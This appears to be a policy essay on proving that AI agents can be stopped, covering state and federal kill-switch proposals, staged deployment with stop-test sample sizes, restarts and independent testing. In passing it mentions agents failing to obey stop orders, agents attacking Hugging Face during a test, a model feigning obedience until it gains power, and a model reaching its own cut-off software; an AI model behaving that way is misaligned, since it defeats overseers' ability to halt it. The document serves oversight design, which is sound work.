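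Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

The October revision of Perez's paper also qualifies the finding, reported earlier, that most unstopped incidents lacked legal authority. This was mostly true of informational, economic and societal harms, while for physical harms and for agents the missing element was mostly technical. A law that only names an official with the power to order a stop would so leave much of the problem with agents unsolved. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents separately, under rules fixed in advance, but they too may share mistakes.

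California has gone furthest towards requiring proof. Newsom's order of 18 September asked experts whether the law should require a kill switch, with continuing independent checks, but did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. It recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This improves on SB 1047, which would only have required developers to maintain that ability. Independent organisations licensed by the state would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns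 of dangerous AI models*. State officials could also order an immediate halt, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. All of this needs legislation, and California has no such power today.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to "maintain a technical capability" for shutdown, according to its official title. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. On 26 November, four months after its introduction, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted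 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rep. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

The department would have to issue detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and these would presumably include any required test. The bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties, while the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

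None of these accounts of the California and federal proposals mentions a maximum failure rate for stopping. A maximum alone would achieve little, because a model's failure rate can vary as widely with the instruction as Grok 4's did. Lawmakers would also have to specify the situations, the wording and the scoring, or require developers to publish their own choices. Such details may fit better in a technical standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", and thezvi writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body would be a suitable place to develop a common stop test, though the three companies would then be writing a test for their own models.

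### Proving less in advance

Releasing an agent in stages reduces how much evidence each deployment decision requires. A developer who releases it to everyone at once, with all its capabilities, needs all the evidence beforehand. OpenAI uses three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by its own staff, and public release. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring at the start, and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as access widens.

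The mail agent could gain its powers in the same way:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Failure rate to rule out | Obeyed orders needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Suggest changes | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Limited use | Archive mail, with an undo button | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Full use | Delete mail | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Real stop orders from each stage also serve as evidence for the next. If 200 staff each stopped the agent once a month, they would issue 299 orders in about six weeks, but 2,995 would take them 15 months. At the same rate, 2,000 users in the limited stage would issue 2,995 orders in about six weeks.

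Evidence from an early stage of deployment only partly applies to later ones. An agent that merely makes suggestions gives up little by stopping, so its obedience is weak evidence that it would stop halfway through clearing a mailbox. A model that deliberately obeyed only until it had greater powers would pass every early stage. Staging is also unsuitable where a single failure would be a catastrophe, because it works by letting some failures happen while they do little harm. An early stage is safe only if its limits hold, and limits can fail even before deployment, as they did when agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

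A safety case should also specify what must happen before an agent restarts after an emergency stop. Perez describes a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in steps and relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. The restart depended on evidence of this specific repair. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI barely address restarts.

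A well-organised safety case reduces retesting because it shows which evidence depends on which part of the system. If the developer changes only the list of phrases that trigger the cut-off, the tests of the model's obedience remain valid, but the cut-off needs new drills. A new model requires new tests of obedience. It also casts doubt on the evidence for the cut-off, even if that software is unchanged, because a more capable model may be able to access it. A change to the agent's powers affects almost everything, including how quickly someone has to notice a problem.

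According to Financial Express, Jason Goldman, one of California's four advisers, asks who verifies that a company's safety claims are true and that its model can really be shut down. Independent testers help here because a developer knows which stop orders it used in training and has an interest in a pass. An outside tester can keep a set of stop orders secret and use them only once, so that the agent cannot have learned them. The tester needs the actual product and its harness to do this. Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access".

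Testers who depend on developers for work may hesitate to fail them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The state's advisers suggest that officials, not companies, might assign auditors to each evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have a federal official license assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new audit duties, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping more protective state laws.

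California does not have to publish its criteria for licensed testers until 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Until then, a buyer can set the same conditions by contract. The buyer would choose and pay the tester, keep the stop commands secret until the day of the test, and require a new test before any change to the model or its powers takes effect.
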